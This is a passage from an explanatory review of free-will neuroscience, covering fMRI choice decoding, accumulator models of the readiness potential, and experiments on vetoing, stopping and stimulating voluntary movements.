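Soon and colleagues' participants showed the same habit. Allefeld, Soon and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the records in *Sequential dependencies between trials in free choice tasks* and found that the previous choice predicted the next with 64% accuracy in the button experiment and 62% in the adding and subtracting one. They stressed that the choices were still close to random. By their measure, each button choice carried 0.94 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. But a person who switches 64% of the time also produces about 0.94 bits per choice, so a sequence can look almost random by this measure and still be as predictable from the previous choice as it was from brain activity.

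Equal numbers of each choice do not solve the problem either. In the fMRI study *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, people chose which of two patterns to imagine. They picked one 50.4% of the time and the other 49.6%, but they switched from their previous choice on 58.6% of trials.

The previous choice could explain the fMRI results only if the scans contained some trace of it. Lages and Jaworska suggest that blood-oxygen changes from the last press might linger, especially when people press again quickly. Soon replies that the predictive signal did not appear until more than 17 seconds after the previous choice. A leftover signal should have been strongest at the start of the trial and then faded, but this one did the opposite. Lages and Jaworska acknowledge that this pattern seems to contradict a simple carry-over.

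However, memory could also produce this pattern if a person thinks back to the last choice only when preparing to make the next one. Lages, Boyle and Jaworska (2013) therefore argue in *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes?* that a return to chance between choices does not rule out an influence of the previous choice.

Soon also argues that the numbers do not work. Suppose the decoder reads only the previous choice, with accuracy *p*, and the person switches 64% of the time. Its prediction is right if it reads the previous choice correctly and the person switches, or if it makes a mistake and the person repeats. To reach 60% overall, it needs:

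0.64*p* + 0.36(1 − *p*) = 0.60, so *p* ≈ 0.86

The decoder would have to identify a choice made many seconds earlier 86% of the time. Even in the motor cortex, while people were pressing the button, accuracy stayed below 80%. This makes the objection look less likely, but the calculation is for single choices, and Allefeld and colleagues warn against directly comparing such figures with the fMRI accuracies, which come from patterns estimated over whole runs.

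The strongest reply is a 2014 reanalysis by Soon and others, which used the same brain data but labelled each trial with the previous choice instead of the upcoming one. If the decoder had been detecting a memory of the previous choice, its accuracy should have risen. It was not significantly above chance in either experiment. The experiments had 12 and 17 participants, so this result does not exclude a small contribution from memory, but it makes memory an unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

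As a cleaner test, Lages and colleagues propose decoding the choices that follow a left press separately from those that follow a right press. The previous choice is then the same throughout each analysis, so it cannot help predict the next one. They also suggest comparing the accuracy with scores from data with shuffled labels. Shuffling is a good check on the 50% benchmark, but on its own it would not rule out help from the previous choice, because it also destroys any link between that choice and the brain activity.

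### What 60 correct predictions out of 100 mean

Suppose a decoder predicts 100 single choices, 50 left and 50 right, and gets 60 of them right. Guessing would get 50 right on average, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time. The decoder has probably found something, but its advantage is only ten choices. Very different situations could produce the same score:

| Before the reported decision | What the decoder detects | Correct predictions |
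|---|---|---|
| All 100 choices are settled | A faint and noisy sign of each choice | 60 |
| 20 choices are settled and 80 are open | The 20 settled choices, with guesses for the rest | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| No choice is settled, but each leans 60 to 40 | The direction of each leaning | 60 |

A biased coin is an example of the last situation. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, anyone who always predicts heads will be right about 60% of the time. The prediction rests on a real physical cause of the results, the coin's bias, which they could measure an hour before the toss. But the bias does not settle how any particular toss will land, and it is not a decision.

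Always guessing the same side would be correct only 50 times here, because the 100 choices are split equally between left and right. A predictor can do better if each choice depends on the one before. For example, after a left choice, the person tosses a coin that gives "right" 60% of the time, and after a right choice, a coin that gives "left" 60% of the time. The 50 choices that follow a left one contain 30 rights and 20 lefts, and the 50 that follow a right one contain 30 lefts and 20 rights. There are still 50 of each, but predicting a switch every time is correct 60 times. A brain signal that showed which coin the person was about to toss would allow the same score before the toss.

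### Whether the early activity is a decision

Low prediction accuracy does not show that the choice was still undecided. Soon points out that even during the press, when the choice is certainly settled, scans of the motor cortex do not perfectly reveal which button was chosen. Accuracy was already as high as 80% for some individuals, and better equipment might extract more from the early activity, though that activity may not contain the missing information.

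How the signal develops is more informative. In the experiment by Bode and colleagues, the predictive pattern became more stable and more predictive as the reported decision approached. This fits a leaning that grows stronger. If people had instead settled on a button seven seconds ahead and stored the choice, the pattern might be expected to stay much the same until they pressed, unless the stored choice became easier to detect. The 2008 data are less clear, because the information in one frontopolar area was already at its peak at the earliest time the researchers examined.

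It is also uncertain how unconscious the early activity was. In a control experiment, seven people consciously chose a button when they saw a cue and pressed it after a delay. The frontopolar cortex carried information about the choice while they were making it. Activity there can therefore accompany conscious choosing, so finding it early does not show that the person had no conscious preference. Lages and Jaworska suggest that people may have had a changing inclination towards one button all along and reported a "decision" only when they decided to press. However, when eight participants separately timed when they chose a button and when they decided to press it, the two times were about the same.

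In a 2008 press release carried by the German science news service idw, the researchers said they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can still reverse a decision that these areas have prepared.

Reversibility alone would not show that the early activity isn't yet a decision, because people also change their minds about decisions they have consciously made. The relevant question is whether the early activity would lead to the predicted choice if nothing new happened, and an accuracy of 60% cannot show that it would. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* argues that when a person finds the options equally good, brain activity may help to bring about a choice at a certain time without fixing which option the person chooses. The fMRI studies do predict the option itself, but the paper argues that they give no good reason to think that earlier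 events determine it.

To find out whether a predicted action can still change, researchers have to intervene before it happens. Some experiments do this by telling people to stop when a real-time decoder predicts that they are about to act.

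## Computer models of how a spontaneous movement starts

In 1983 Libet and colleagues rejected the idea that people move when random brain fluctuations happen to reach a threshold. They thought something would still have to push the fluctuations towards the threshold, starting when the averaged readiness potential (RP) starts. Almost thirty years later, a computer model showed that fluctuations can produce an averaged ramp like the RP even if nothing begins when the ramp does, so this objection fails. It is much less certain that the brain works this way, because most of the same data also fit a model in which the moment of moving is fixed seconds in advance.

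### A leaky accumulator with a threshold

Psychologists often use accumulator models to explain how people make decisions about what they see. In these models, a driver in fog gathers evidence of a car ahead and brakes once that evidence reaches a threshold. People doing Libet's task have no such evidence to gather, because they are asked to move for no particular reason. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene proposed in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (2012) that the brain uses the same mechanism here, with its own background fluctuations as input.

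Their model follows a single quantity, *x*, which represents how close the brain is to starting the movement. It begins each trial at 0 and changes at every step by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*) Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

The symbols have these meanings and values:

- Δ*t* is the length of a step, 0.001 seconds.
- *I* is a constant push towards the threshold, 0.11. It represents the mild pressure to move soon that people feel because they know the experimenter expects a movement. Later papers call it the "imperative".
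- *k* is the leak, 0.5. The larger *x* is, the faster it drains away.
- *ξ* is the noise, a random number drawn afresh at every step from a bell curve centred on 0.
- *c* sets the size of the noise, 0.1.

When *x* reaches a threshold of 0.298, the movement starts and the trial ends.

Without noise, *x* would rise until the leak exactly cancelled the push. That happens when *kx* = *I*, so the resting level is

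*I*/*k* = 0.11/0.5 = 0.22

This is below the threshold, so the push alone would never start a movement. The noise has to supply the remaining 0.078. A typical random step changes *x* by about 0.003, up or down, and many of these steps cancel out. But without the leak, the typical net change would grow with the square root of time and reach about 0.08 after 0.6 seconds. An ordinary run of mostly upward steps can therefore carry *x* over the threshold at almost any time, and when the movement starts depends on when such a run occurs.

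The push still matters because it brings *x* within reach of the threshold. If the threshold were twice as high, *x* would almost never reach it, whereas real participants rarely wait longer than about 20 seconds.

### Why averaging backwards produces a ramp

Back-averaging the model's runs, as researchers do with EEG recordings, shows where its ramp comes from:

1. Run the model many times and line up the runs at the moment each one reaches 0.298. All of them now have the same value at that moment, however they got there.
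2. A few milliseconds earlier, every run must have been just below the threshold, because *x* changes only slightly at each step.
3. Further back, the runs differ more. Some were climbing slowly, while others had dipped and were about to recover. Their average is lower.
4. Several seconds back, the value of *x* says very little about when the crossing will come, because the leak has since drained away most of the earlier fluctuations. The average levels off at whatever is usual for runs that have not yet crossed.

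These averages form a smooth curve that rises more and more steeply towards the crossing. The curve looks like the RP when turned upside down, because the RP is a negative voltage. But a single run might drift downwards for two seconds and then rise to the threshold in the last third of a second.

Weather records would show the same effect. Suppose we line up the last hundred Julys by their first day above 30 °C and average the temperatures across years for each day before it. The average will rise towards the hot day because warm days tend to cluster. In some years the temperature will have jumped overnight, and the point where the averaged curve turns upwards need not mark the start of any process.

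Schurger and colleagues call this a backward selection bias, because the average includes only stretches of recording that end in a movement. The bias undermines Libet's premise that a process begins before each movement at about the time the averaged RP does. It also affects Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman's single-neuron decoder, which compared activity just before the urge with activity earlier in the trial. If activity fluctuates slowly and the analysis selects trials by how they end, the two periods will differ even if nothing has been decided.

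The model also doesn't need a push that begins with the RP, because its push is constant from the start of the trial. The ramp can appear even without a push. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, set the push, *I*, to zero, lowered the threshold to match, and still obtained a curve with the typical shape of an RP. However, the model no longer produced realistic waiting times.

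### Fitting the waiting times and the RP

Many processes can produce a smooth ramp, so a good fit to the RP alone would be weak evidence for the model. Schurger and colleagues therefore set the model's parameters using how long people waited before each movement instead. Sixteen people did Libet's task, making 50 movements each. Most waits were moderate and a few were very long. The researchers chose the push, leak and threshold that best reproduced this pattern.

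They then kept those values and compared the model's averaged ramp with the averaged RP of the 14 people who had one. From 3 seconds to 150 ms before the button press, the ramp accounted for 96% of the variation in the averaged RP. The researchers left out the last 150 ms because they attribute that activity to carrying out the movement. Slightly different values fitted the RP less well.

The model also predicts that people who wait longer on average will vary more in how long they wait. Across participants, the correlation between the two was 0.9.

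Two patterns in people's timing did not fit the model. People tended to wait longer after a trial with a long wait, whereas in the model each trial is independent of the last. They also slightly preferred to press while the spot was in the lower half of the clock. Some of the timing therefore came from habit or strategy, despite the instruction to be spontaneous.

### Interrupting people with a click

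If activity is always fluctuating, it should sometimes be close to the threshold when nobody is about to move. To test this, Schurger and colleagues repeated the task with a click at an unpredictable moment, and people had to press the button as fast as they could when they heard it. The model predicts faster responses when the click comes while *x* is high. The fast responses should therefore follow an RP-like signal that starts well before the click.

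The researchers compared the fastest third of each person's responses with the slowest third. In the 13 people analysed, the signal during the last half-second before the click was more negative before fast responses. Nobody could have been preparing for the click. People said "coincidence" if the click came just as they were about to move anyway, and the researchers excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. If people had simply become readier to move the longer they waited, fast responses would have been more common late in a trial, but they were not.

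This is the model's most impressive success, because it concerns moments that Libet's method never examined. But changes in alertness might also explain the result. The signal was almost as negative before responses of medium speed as before fast ones, so mainly the slow responses stood out. People may have been less alert on the slow trials, which could have both made the signal less negative and slowed the response. Such changes in alertness need not depend on how long the trial has lasted.

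### A steady build-up with a random slope

Bogler and colleagues point out that nobody measured the fluctuations in these experiments. The researchers inferred them from averages and waiting times, which the linear ballistic accumulator, a model without any noise during the trial, can also reproduce. Psychologists developed this model for decisions about what people see.

At the beginning of each trial, this model draws a starting level and a slope at random. The activity then rises in a straight line until it reaches the threshold for movement, so the time of the movement is fixed as soon as the trial begins. Bogler and colleagues used starting levels between 0 and 4,000, a threshold of 6,000 and an average slope of 1 per step. If a step is a millisecond, a trial that starts at 2,000 will end in a movement after 4 seconds with a slope of 1, or after 8 seconds with a slope of 0.5.

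Averaging these straight lines backwards from the crossing also gives a curve like the RP. Steep lines begin shortly before the crossing, so they contribute only to the last part of the average. Further back, only the shallow lines remain, so the curve flattens. The waiting times also have a realistic long tail.

The rival model also predicts the result of the click experiment, since a click that comes when the line is already high should produce a faster response. Its line only rises, so it should be closer to the threshold late in the trial, and fast responses should tend to come then. The noise model should show some of the same tendency, because it also starts each trial at zero and climbs for several seconds. A test on 13 people cannot easily tell the two models apart.

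In the interruption study by Gavenas and colleagues, only a randomly wandering accumulator reproduced the data, which counts against the straight-line model. However, that comparison depends on assumptions about how people judge whether they were preparing to move.

### How much the noise contributes

According to Schurger and colleagues, the brain moves its activity closer to the threshold, where it stays until it crosses by chance. Bogler and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times and found that it does not behave this way. On average, *x* needs about 5 seconds to get 90% of the way to its resting level, but 52.7% of the runs had already ended in a movement by then. In the longer runs, *x* often fell far below the resting level and then climbed again.

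They also calculated that, by the time of the crossing, the push had contributed a total of 0.70 on average and the noise had contributed nothing. The leak must have removed about 0.40, since the threshold is 0.298. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door and the noise to a weak person whose slight rattle finally opens it.

The average of zero is weaker evidence against the noise model than it seems, because noise that goes up as often as down tends to average out over thousands of runs, however strongly it affects each one. The noise speeds up the short trials and delays the long ones. Bogler and colleagues agree that, in the model, noise explains all the differences in waiting time.

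The balance between the push and the noise also depends on the length of time. In a single millisecond, a typical random step is nearly 30 times as large as the push. Over one second the two are about equal, and over ten seconds the push adds up to more than three times the typical total from the noise. So the push largely explains why the person moves within a reasonable time, and the noise explains why they move at that particular moment.

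### A version with slower noise

The 2012 model uses white noise, meaning that the noise at each step is unrelated to the noise before it. Fluctuations in brain activity are "pink" noise, in which slow swings are larger than fast ones. The strength of either kind of noise at a frequency *f* is proportional to 1/*f*^β, where β is 0 for white noise and increases as the slow swings become more dominant.

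In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, Schurger (2018) reanalysed the earlier data with pink noise. The best fit had a β of 1.4, close to the average of 1.34 measured in the participants' EEG. He also proposed that the scalp electrodes might pick up the noise that goes into the accumulator rather than the accumulated total. The total might exist in only a small group of neurons, whereas a large network could share the input.

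| | 2012 model | 2018 model |
|---|---|---|
| Push, *I* | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Leak, *k* | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Resting level, *I*/*k* | 0.22 | 0.167 |
| Threshold | 0.298 | 0.1256 |
| Noise | White | Pink, β = 1.4 |
| What the RP reflects | The accumulated total | The noise going in |

The two proposals about the RP make opposite predictions. If someone moves after a short wait, the input must have been high for most of that time, so an RP that reflects the input should be larger a second or so before the movement than it is after a long wait. The accumulated total has to climb steeply in a short trial, so it should still be low at that point. In the data, the RP from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds before the movement was larger after short waits, as expected if it reflects the input. In Fong and colleagues' recordings, the steepness of the left-hemisphere RP was not reliably related to the speed of the decision,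 which also makes the RP unlikely to be a measure of the accumulated total.

Schurger added a second, slightly lower threshold that warns the brain of the coming movement and so contributes to W, the reported time of the urge. After a long wait, activity usually climbs more slowly and takes longer to get from the lower threshold to the upper one, so W should be earlier. The correlation between waiting time and W was in the predicted direction in 13 of 14 people, but it was only −0.116, so waiting time explains little more than 1% of the variation in W. W was about 12 ms earlier for each extra second of waiting.

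The revised model loses a distinctive feature of the first version, its need for noise to start a movement. Bogler and colleagues point out that its resting level of 0.167 is above its threshold of 0.1256. Without any noise, *x* would cross the threshold after about 2.3 seconds. Noise still affects when the movement starts.

A single equation also doesn't explain how groups of neurons could produce such fluctuations. Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025), in *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, simulated a network built to resemble areas of the frontal and temporal cortex. Slow ramps arose spontaneously in the network, which reproduced both the waiting times and the RP.

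### Recordings from rats and crayfish

Recordings from inside the brain could provide the direct evidence that scalp recordings lack. In a 2014 study by Murakami and colleagues, rats could wait for a large reward or give up at any time and take a smaller one. According to Schurger, the researchers found two kinds of neurons side by side in a motor area called M2. Some fired at a steady rate related to how long the rat would wait, like the input to an accumulator. Others increased their firing to a fixed level just as the rat gave up, like the accumulator's output.

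Bogler and colleagues interpret the same recordings differently. In the published graphs, neurons predicted the waiting time only for brief periods, most of them around or even before the start of the trial. An accumulator that adds up noise throughout the trial should receive its most informative input later. The early signal might instead reflect how soon the rat expected the large reward, which would fit a model that fixes the slope at the start.

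Crayfish have a few neurons large enough for researchers to record from inside while the animal decides when to walk. Kagaya, Kubota and Nakajima (2022), in *Self-organized criticality for dendritic readiness potential*, studied one that shows a build-up before walking. Even while the animal rested, input reached the neuron in bursts of widely varying size, like avalanches on a growing sandpile. A simulated sandpile also produced an RP-like curve when the researchers lined up its activity at a threshold.

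If avalanches of every size shape the RP, as Kagaya and colleagues argue, it has no specific starting point. Every comparison between W and the onset of the RP would then use an onset created by the researchers' choice of measurement method. Their crayfish data do not fully match the human model of Schurger and colleagues, because 49 of the 76 neurons tested fitted the avalanche pattern and the model did not.

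### Looking for the RP when nobody moves

The noise model implies that activity often approaches the threshold and then falls without crossing it. In 2020 Travers, Khalighinejad, Schurger and Haggard searched EEG recordings for such events. Discover's *the ghost of libet returns* describes the study as a twist because Schurger helped write it and it casts doubt on his own theory.

Researchers used the average readiness potential (RP) as a template and searched for similar stretches of brain activity at other times. They found many, but these were just as common when people were not allowed to move as when they later moved of their own accord. Stretches that matched the RP's shape over time also tended to have a different distribution over the scalp. Simulated pink noise produced similar matches. The researchers concluded that the matches were false alarms and that the RP may be specific to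 self-initiated movement.

This result is a problem for the view that the RP is only background noise, but less so for the 2012 model, in which the smooth ramp exists only in the average. Searching single recordings for that ramp could miss the real near-crossings, which may be short and irregular. But researchers would then need another way to recognise a near-crossing, or the prediction would be very hard to test.

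Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, measured how much the EEG varied from trial to trial while people waited for a target on a screen. In some blocks people could skip the rest of the wait whenever they liked, and in others they had to skip when told to. The recordings became more alike before the skips people chose themselves. An accumulator model could reproduce this only if its input noise also decreased before the action, whereas the original model keeps the strength of the noise constant. The drop in variability suggests a fairly consistent process of preparation.

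In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, Jeay-Bizot and colleagues had fifteen people look at pictures of nature and either press a key to see the next one or wait for the computer to change it after a similar delay. They then tested whether a decoder could identify the type of trial from the EEG. The averaged signal built up for about a second before the key press, but the decoder could reliably detect an upcoming press only about 100 ms beforehand.

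The comparison avoids the backward selection bias because half of the recordings do not end in a movement, but it cannot rule out an earlier difference. One of the study's reviewers noted that the decoder's accuracy was slightly above chance before that point, and that 15 people may be too few to detect a weak signal. The reviewer added that an earlier difference would not refute a late decision, since activity can be closer to the threshold well before crossing it.

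### What would separate the models

In the 2012 noise model, the time of the movement isn't settled until shortly beforehand, whereas in the random-slope model the starting level and the slope fix it when the trial begins. A sufficiently clear recording of a single trial could show which model is right. Under the random-slope model, a clean recording of the first half-second would be enough to predict when the person will move, and later recordings would add nothing. Under the noise model, early activity soon loses its predictive value. If one ignores the threshold, the correlation between *x* now and *x* after *t* seconds is *e*^(−0.5*t*), which is 0.37 after two seconds and 0.08 after five.

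A second test would be to stimulate the relevant neurons briefly, raising their activity a little but not enough to start a movement. In the 2012 model, the extra activity leaks away and has little effect on a movement that comes five seconds later. In the random-slope model nothing leaks, so the stimulation should make the movement happen earlier by the same amount, however early the stimulation comes.

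Pink noise makes both tests harder to interpret. A swing that lasts ten seconds is almost constant within a short trial, so it looks much like a slope chosen at the start. The most informative check is then whether activity in the middle of a trial improves on a prediction made from the early activity alone.

Scalp EEG is probably too noisy to test these models, because it mixes in fluctuations from many areas unrelated to the movement. The most relevant recordings so far come from mice. In *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions* (2025), researchers recorded single neurons in eight brain areas while the animals started actions on their own. Activity in all eight areas predicted the time of the action, up to several seconds ahead. The activity fitted a drive that started at a different value and rate on each trial and sped up as the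 trial went on. Noise added some variability, but the drive alone was enough to trigger the action.

This favours something close to the random-slope model, but with a curve instead of a straight line. It is also compatible with the 2018 idea that the push can reach the threshold alone. It is still unclear which model is right for people.

### Where the decision lies if noise settles the timing

Schurger and colleagues suggest using "decision" only for the threshold crossing, which they place about 150 ms before the button press. At about that time, the RP becomes stronger on one side of the head and the motor cortex abruptly more excitable. They compare the crossing to tipping the first in a row of dominoes. The rest will normally fall, but someone could still remove one of the last dominoes in time, so a late veto remains possible.

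On this account, Libet's gap largely disappears. The participants' average W was 152 ms before the press, almost exactly the time of the decision in the model. People would then be reporting the time of their decisions fairly accurately, and the apparent delay would come from treating the start of the RP as the decision.

The agreement between the two times is suggestive, but it is weak evidence because instructions and later events can shift W. The 2018 model links W to a warning threshold that activity crosses before the threshold for moving, so the two versions differ on whether the urge comes with the decision or slightly before it. Neither includes any way for the urge to affect the movement, so neither can show whether it does.

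One can also doubt that the crossing is *the* decision. Schurger and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a cup of coffee within reach while reading the newspaper. The reader will take a sip sooner or later, and a random fluctuation may explain why the hand moves now and not half a second later. But the reader's wish for coffee explains why the hand goes to the cup at all. In the model, the push represents that wish. Bogler and colleagues suggest that one could even regard the push as the gradual build-up of an intention to move. The late crossing would then complete a process that began much earlier.

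### Whether a movement caused by noise is the person's own

A chance fluctuation gives people no more control over when they move than an unconscious decision would. Many people still find the noise model reassuring because it removes the unconscious decision that seemed to overrule them.

A defender of the model can reply that the participants chose to leave the timing to chance. When two flatmates toss a coin to decide who washes up, the loser washes up because both agreed to the toss. In the same way, the participants' movements are their own because the participants are doing what they agreed to do.

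This is a reasonable sense of "one's own", but it does not depend on the noise. If the brain fixed a slope at the start of each trial without the person noticing, the person would still be doing what they had agreed to do. Someone who thinks an action belongs to a person because it fits their intentions can accept either model. Neither model includes what others require, which is a conscious self that originates the exact moment of moving.

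The model also does not imply that the brain's activity is undetermined. Schurger describes the noise as variability that comes from elsewhere in the brain, and that activity may have definite causes. Bogler and colleagues distinguish truly random events from events that only look random to someone who does not know their causes, and they note that the two may be hard to tell apart in experiments. The model's fit to the data cannot show whether the brain's noise is truly random, because the simulations used pseudo-random numbers, which a computer calculates by a fixed rule.

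## Experiments that stop, trigger or plan an action

Recording the order of events cannot show whether a conscious urge affects the movement. Before a train reaches a station, the driver releases the brakes at the previous stop and a loudspeaker announces the arrival. If the staff switch off the loudspeaker, the train still comes, but if the driver keeps the brakes on, it doesn't. Someone who only noted the times could not tell which event the arrival depended on.

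Researchers have intervened in voluntary actions by having people cancel movements, stimulating the brain to produce urges, and having people make plans for later. If an intervention changes only one stage of a process and the outcome changes, that stage affects the outcome. Changing only one stage is difficult in a brain, especially when that stage is a conscious experience.

### Cancelling a movement at a prearranged time

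Libet believed that people could consciously veto a movement after feeling the urge to make it. But according to *Predict or classify*, Libet's recordings of the readiness potential (RP) left out the urges that participants let pass, as does any analysis aligned to a button press.

To record a veto, Libet's group had participants plan to move at a preset time and then cancel the movement 100 to 200 ms before it. Libet reports in *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999) that a large RP preceded the veto, and he takes this as a sign that participants really were preparing to act.

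The experiment shows that an RP can occur without a movement. It is weaker evidence that people can veto an intention, because the participants knew from the start that they would cancel. Someone who has agreed to prepare but not move can hardly intend to move. If the participants did not intend to move, the large RP reflected only preparation, which makes it harder to interpret the RP in Libet's main experiment as a decision.

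Libet later reduced his estimate of the time available for a conscious veto from 150 ms to about 100 ms. In the last 50 ms, the motor cortex is already activating nerve cells in the spinal cord, and the rest of the cortex can no longer stop the movement. Before then, conscious will can let the act proceed or block it. The estimate depends on the reported time of the urge, which a late beep or a different instruction can shift by a large part of 100 ms.

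In 1985 Libet left open whether every voluntary act also needs a conscious trigger. By 1999 he considered this unlikely, since people complete habitual acts without any conscious wish that they can report. He now held that unconscious initiatives "bubble up" in the brain and conscious will selects which ones go ahead. He added that this view fits traditional ethics, because most of the Ten Commandments tell people what not to do.

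### Whether the veto begins unconsciously

Libet's own theory implies that awareness takes about half a second of brain activity to form. If so, the activity behind a veto that becomes conscious 100 ms before the movement should begin about 600 ms before the movement. The brain would then start to cancel the movement at around the time it starts to prepare it.

The psychologist Max Velmans suggested in 1991 that a veto with unconscious origins could still be the person's own free choice. Libet rejected this because people are not held responsible for what they do unconsciously, for example during an epileptic seizure. But a person having a seizure makes the same movements whatever reasons there are to stop. Someone who suppresses an insult usually does so because of who is listening, even if the process that stops the insult begins unconsciously.

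Libet proposed instead that a conscious veto might not need unconscious preparation. He argued that becoming aware of an urge and controlling it are different functions, and that no theory of mind and brain requires specific neural activity to determine the control function in advance. Unconscious processes might supply the reasons for and against the act, and might even produce the awareness of the veto, without determining whether the person vetoes the act.

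This is logically possible, but it exempts the veto from the reasoning Libet applied to the urge. Libet also argued that no experiment had ruled it out, but that is weak support because nobody had yet recorded what happens in the brain before a spontaneous veto.

Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013), in *There Is No Free Won't*, looked for brain activity that influences a decision to hold back. On each trial, people saw a coloured circle that meant they should press a key as fast as possible, press it after the shortest possible delay, not press it, or choose freely between pressing fast and delaying. The instruction to press fast was the most common, and fast presses could earn a small reward, which encouraged people to be ready to press every time. In the 13 people analysed, the EEG signal between 150 and 50 ms before the circle appeared was larger when they went on to choose a fast press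 than when they chose to delay.

The title claims more than this result can support. "Inhibition" here meant a short delay, and nobody cancelled a movement. The researchers also had no direct record of what people chose, so they counted the faster half of each person's free responses as fast choices and the slower half as delays. The result might therefore show only that people respond faster when they happen to be readier, as they did in the click experiment by Schurger and colleagues. Free responses also took longer than instructed ones, which suggests that people were still deciding after the circle appeared. The earlier activity may therefore have influenced the choice without fully determining it.

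### Brain activity when people hold back

In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) used fMRI to look for a brain area involved in cancelling one's own actions. Participants prepared to press a key whenever they liked, but on some trials, which they chose themselves, they held back at the last moment. They reported the time of their intention on every trial, so the researchers had a reference point for the scans even without a key press.

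An area on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the dorsal fronto-median cortex, was more active when people held back than when they pressed. The difference was larger in people who held back more often. In a 2009 study by Kühn and colleagues, pressing the key prevented an unpleasant sound, so people had a reason to press. A nearby area was more active when they chose not to. Kühn and colleagues concluded from the connections between areas that a different region makes the decision and the fronto-median area passes on the result. According to *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, experiments with other tasks have found a wider network that includes parts of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex.

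Cancelling a movement is hard to study because it looks the same from outside as never preparing one. *Intentional inhibition in human action* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2012), a review, suggests that people in free-choice experiments may often decide early not to act, because that is easier. The choice also has few consequences, so random variation in brain state may determine it. A scan can show only that brain activity accompanies holding back. That activity may stop the movement, or it may reflect something else, such as uncertainty or regret.

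Direct stimulation provides better evidence that the brain has something like a brake. Before epilepsy surgery, doctors sometimes place electrodes on the surface of a patient's frontal cortex and pass a current through one while the patient rapidly moves the fingers or tongue. At some sites the movement slows or stops, although the patient remains conscious. More than 20 studies since the 1950s have reported this. Mikuni and colleagues think the current merely disrupts areas that normally produce movement. Filevich and Kühn reply that the stopping sites often lie further forward than the sites where stimulation causes movement, and that a weaker current is sometimes enough to stop movement. But the current bypasses any decision by the patient, so these studies do not show what normally applies the brake.

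Brain damage can apparently remove the ability to hold back an action. In anarchic hand syndrome, which typically follows damage to the inner frontal lobes or to the fibres connecting the hemispheres, one hand carries out purposeful actions against the person's will. A patient, G.C., had just said that she would let a cup of tea cool when her right hand picked it up and brought it to her mouth. She had to use her left hand to put it back on the table. Her conscious wish to wait could not control her right hand, though it could still act through her left, so such a wish evidently depends on intact brain pathways to have an effect.

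### A contest against a decoder

Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) tested whether people can still stop once an RP is under way. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review from the same group, describes the experiment as a duel with a computer. Ten people could press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed while a light was green and lost one if they pressed after it turned red.

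In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the EEG from this stage to train a decoder to recognise an approaching movement. In the next two stages, the decoder turned the light red when it detected signs of a movement. Electrodes on the calf recorded when the muscle became active.

People beat the random light in about two thirds of trials but the decoder in only about one third. When the decoder controlled the light, they pressed too late in about 20% of trials. In another 15%, their calf muscle became active but they stopped before pressing the button. In the remaining trials, the light turned red and the muscle stayed inactive.

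The outcome depended largely on when the light turned red. When people pressed the button despite the light, it had nearly always turned red after the muscle became active. When they started to move but stopped in time, it had turned red no earlier than about 200 ms before muscle activity. If the light changed earlier than that, people hardly ever moved. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues therefore placed the "point of no return" at about 200 ms before the movement begins. Gavenas and colleagues later used this figure when they treated key presses within 200 ms of a tone as too late to stop.

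The trials without muscle activity are ambiguous, because the decoder may have raised a false alarm when nobody was about to move. The researchers could check this in two ways. In 40% of the trials in the later stages, the computer recorded the decoder's prediction but left the light green. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 ms before a movement, so the decoder could detect some upcoming movements that early. The researchers also examined a brain rhythm that weakens before movement and has a different source from the RP. This rhythm had weakened in the ambiguous trials but not when the light changed at random. So at least some of the ambiguous trials were probably real cancellations, but the experiment cannot show how many.

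The figure of 200 ms does not mark the moment the brain commits itself, because people need time to see a red light and react to it. In *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, 20 people took an average of 264 ms to stop a movement after a signal. If stopping took equally long in the duel, a light that changed at −200 ms would take effect about 64 ms after the muscle became active. That fits the trials in which people started to move and then stopped. The preparation may remain reversible until much later than −200 ms, and the limit may come mainly from the time people take to react to the light. Matsuhashi and Hallett, who used tones instead of a light, had put the point of no return at about 130 ms.

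The duel is good evidence that the early RP does not make a movement inevitable. It does not test Libet's idea of a conscious veto, because people stopped in response to a light rather than through their own change of mind. They may also have stopped before they were aware of deciding to, as a driver brakes before thinking about it.

Stopping a movement after the RP begins is different from moving without an RP. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants were shown after each movement how large their RP had been, and they tried to find a way of moving that made it smaller. The researchers found no evidence that anyone could, and they suggest that the RP may be an involuntary part of voluntary action. The noise model offers another explanation. If a movement starts only when activity reaches a threshold, the activity will always be high just before a movement, whatever strategy the person tries.

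### Producing an urge with an electric current

Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991), in *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated the brains of 13 epilepsy patients through electrodes on the brain's inner surface. Stimulating the supplementary motor area (SMA) caused movements, but it also made some patients feel an urge to move a particular part of the body without moving it. A stronger current at the same place could produce a movement.

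Such urges are uncommon. When doctors later stimulated this part of the brain 452 times in another group of patients, only two produced an urge without a visible movement. It is therefore unclear how much we can learn about the area's normal function from the original reports.

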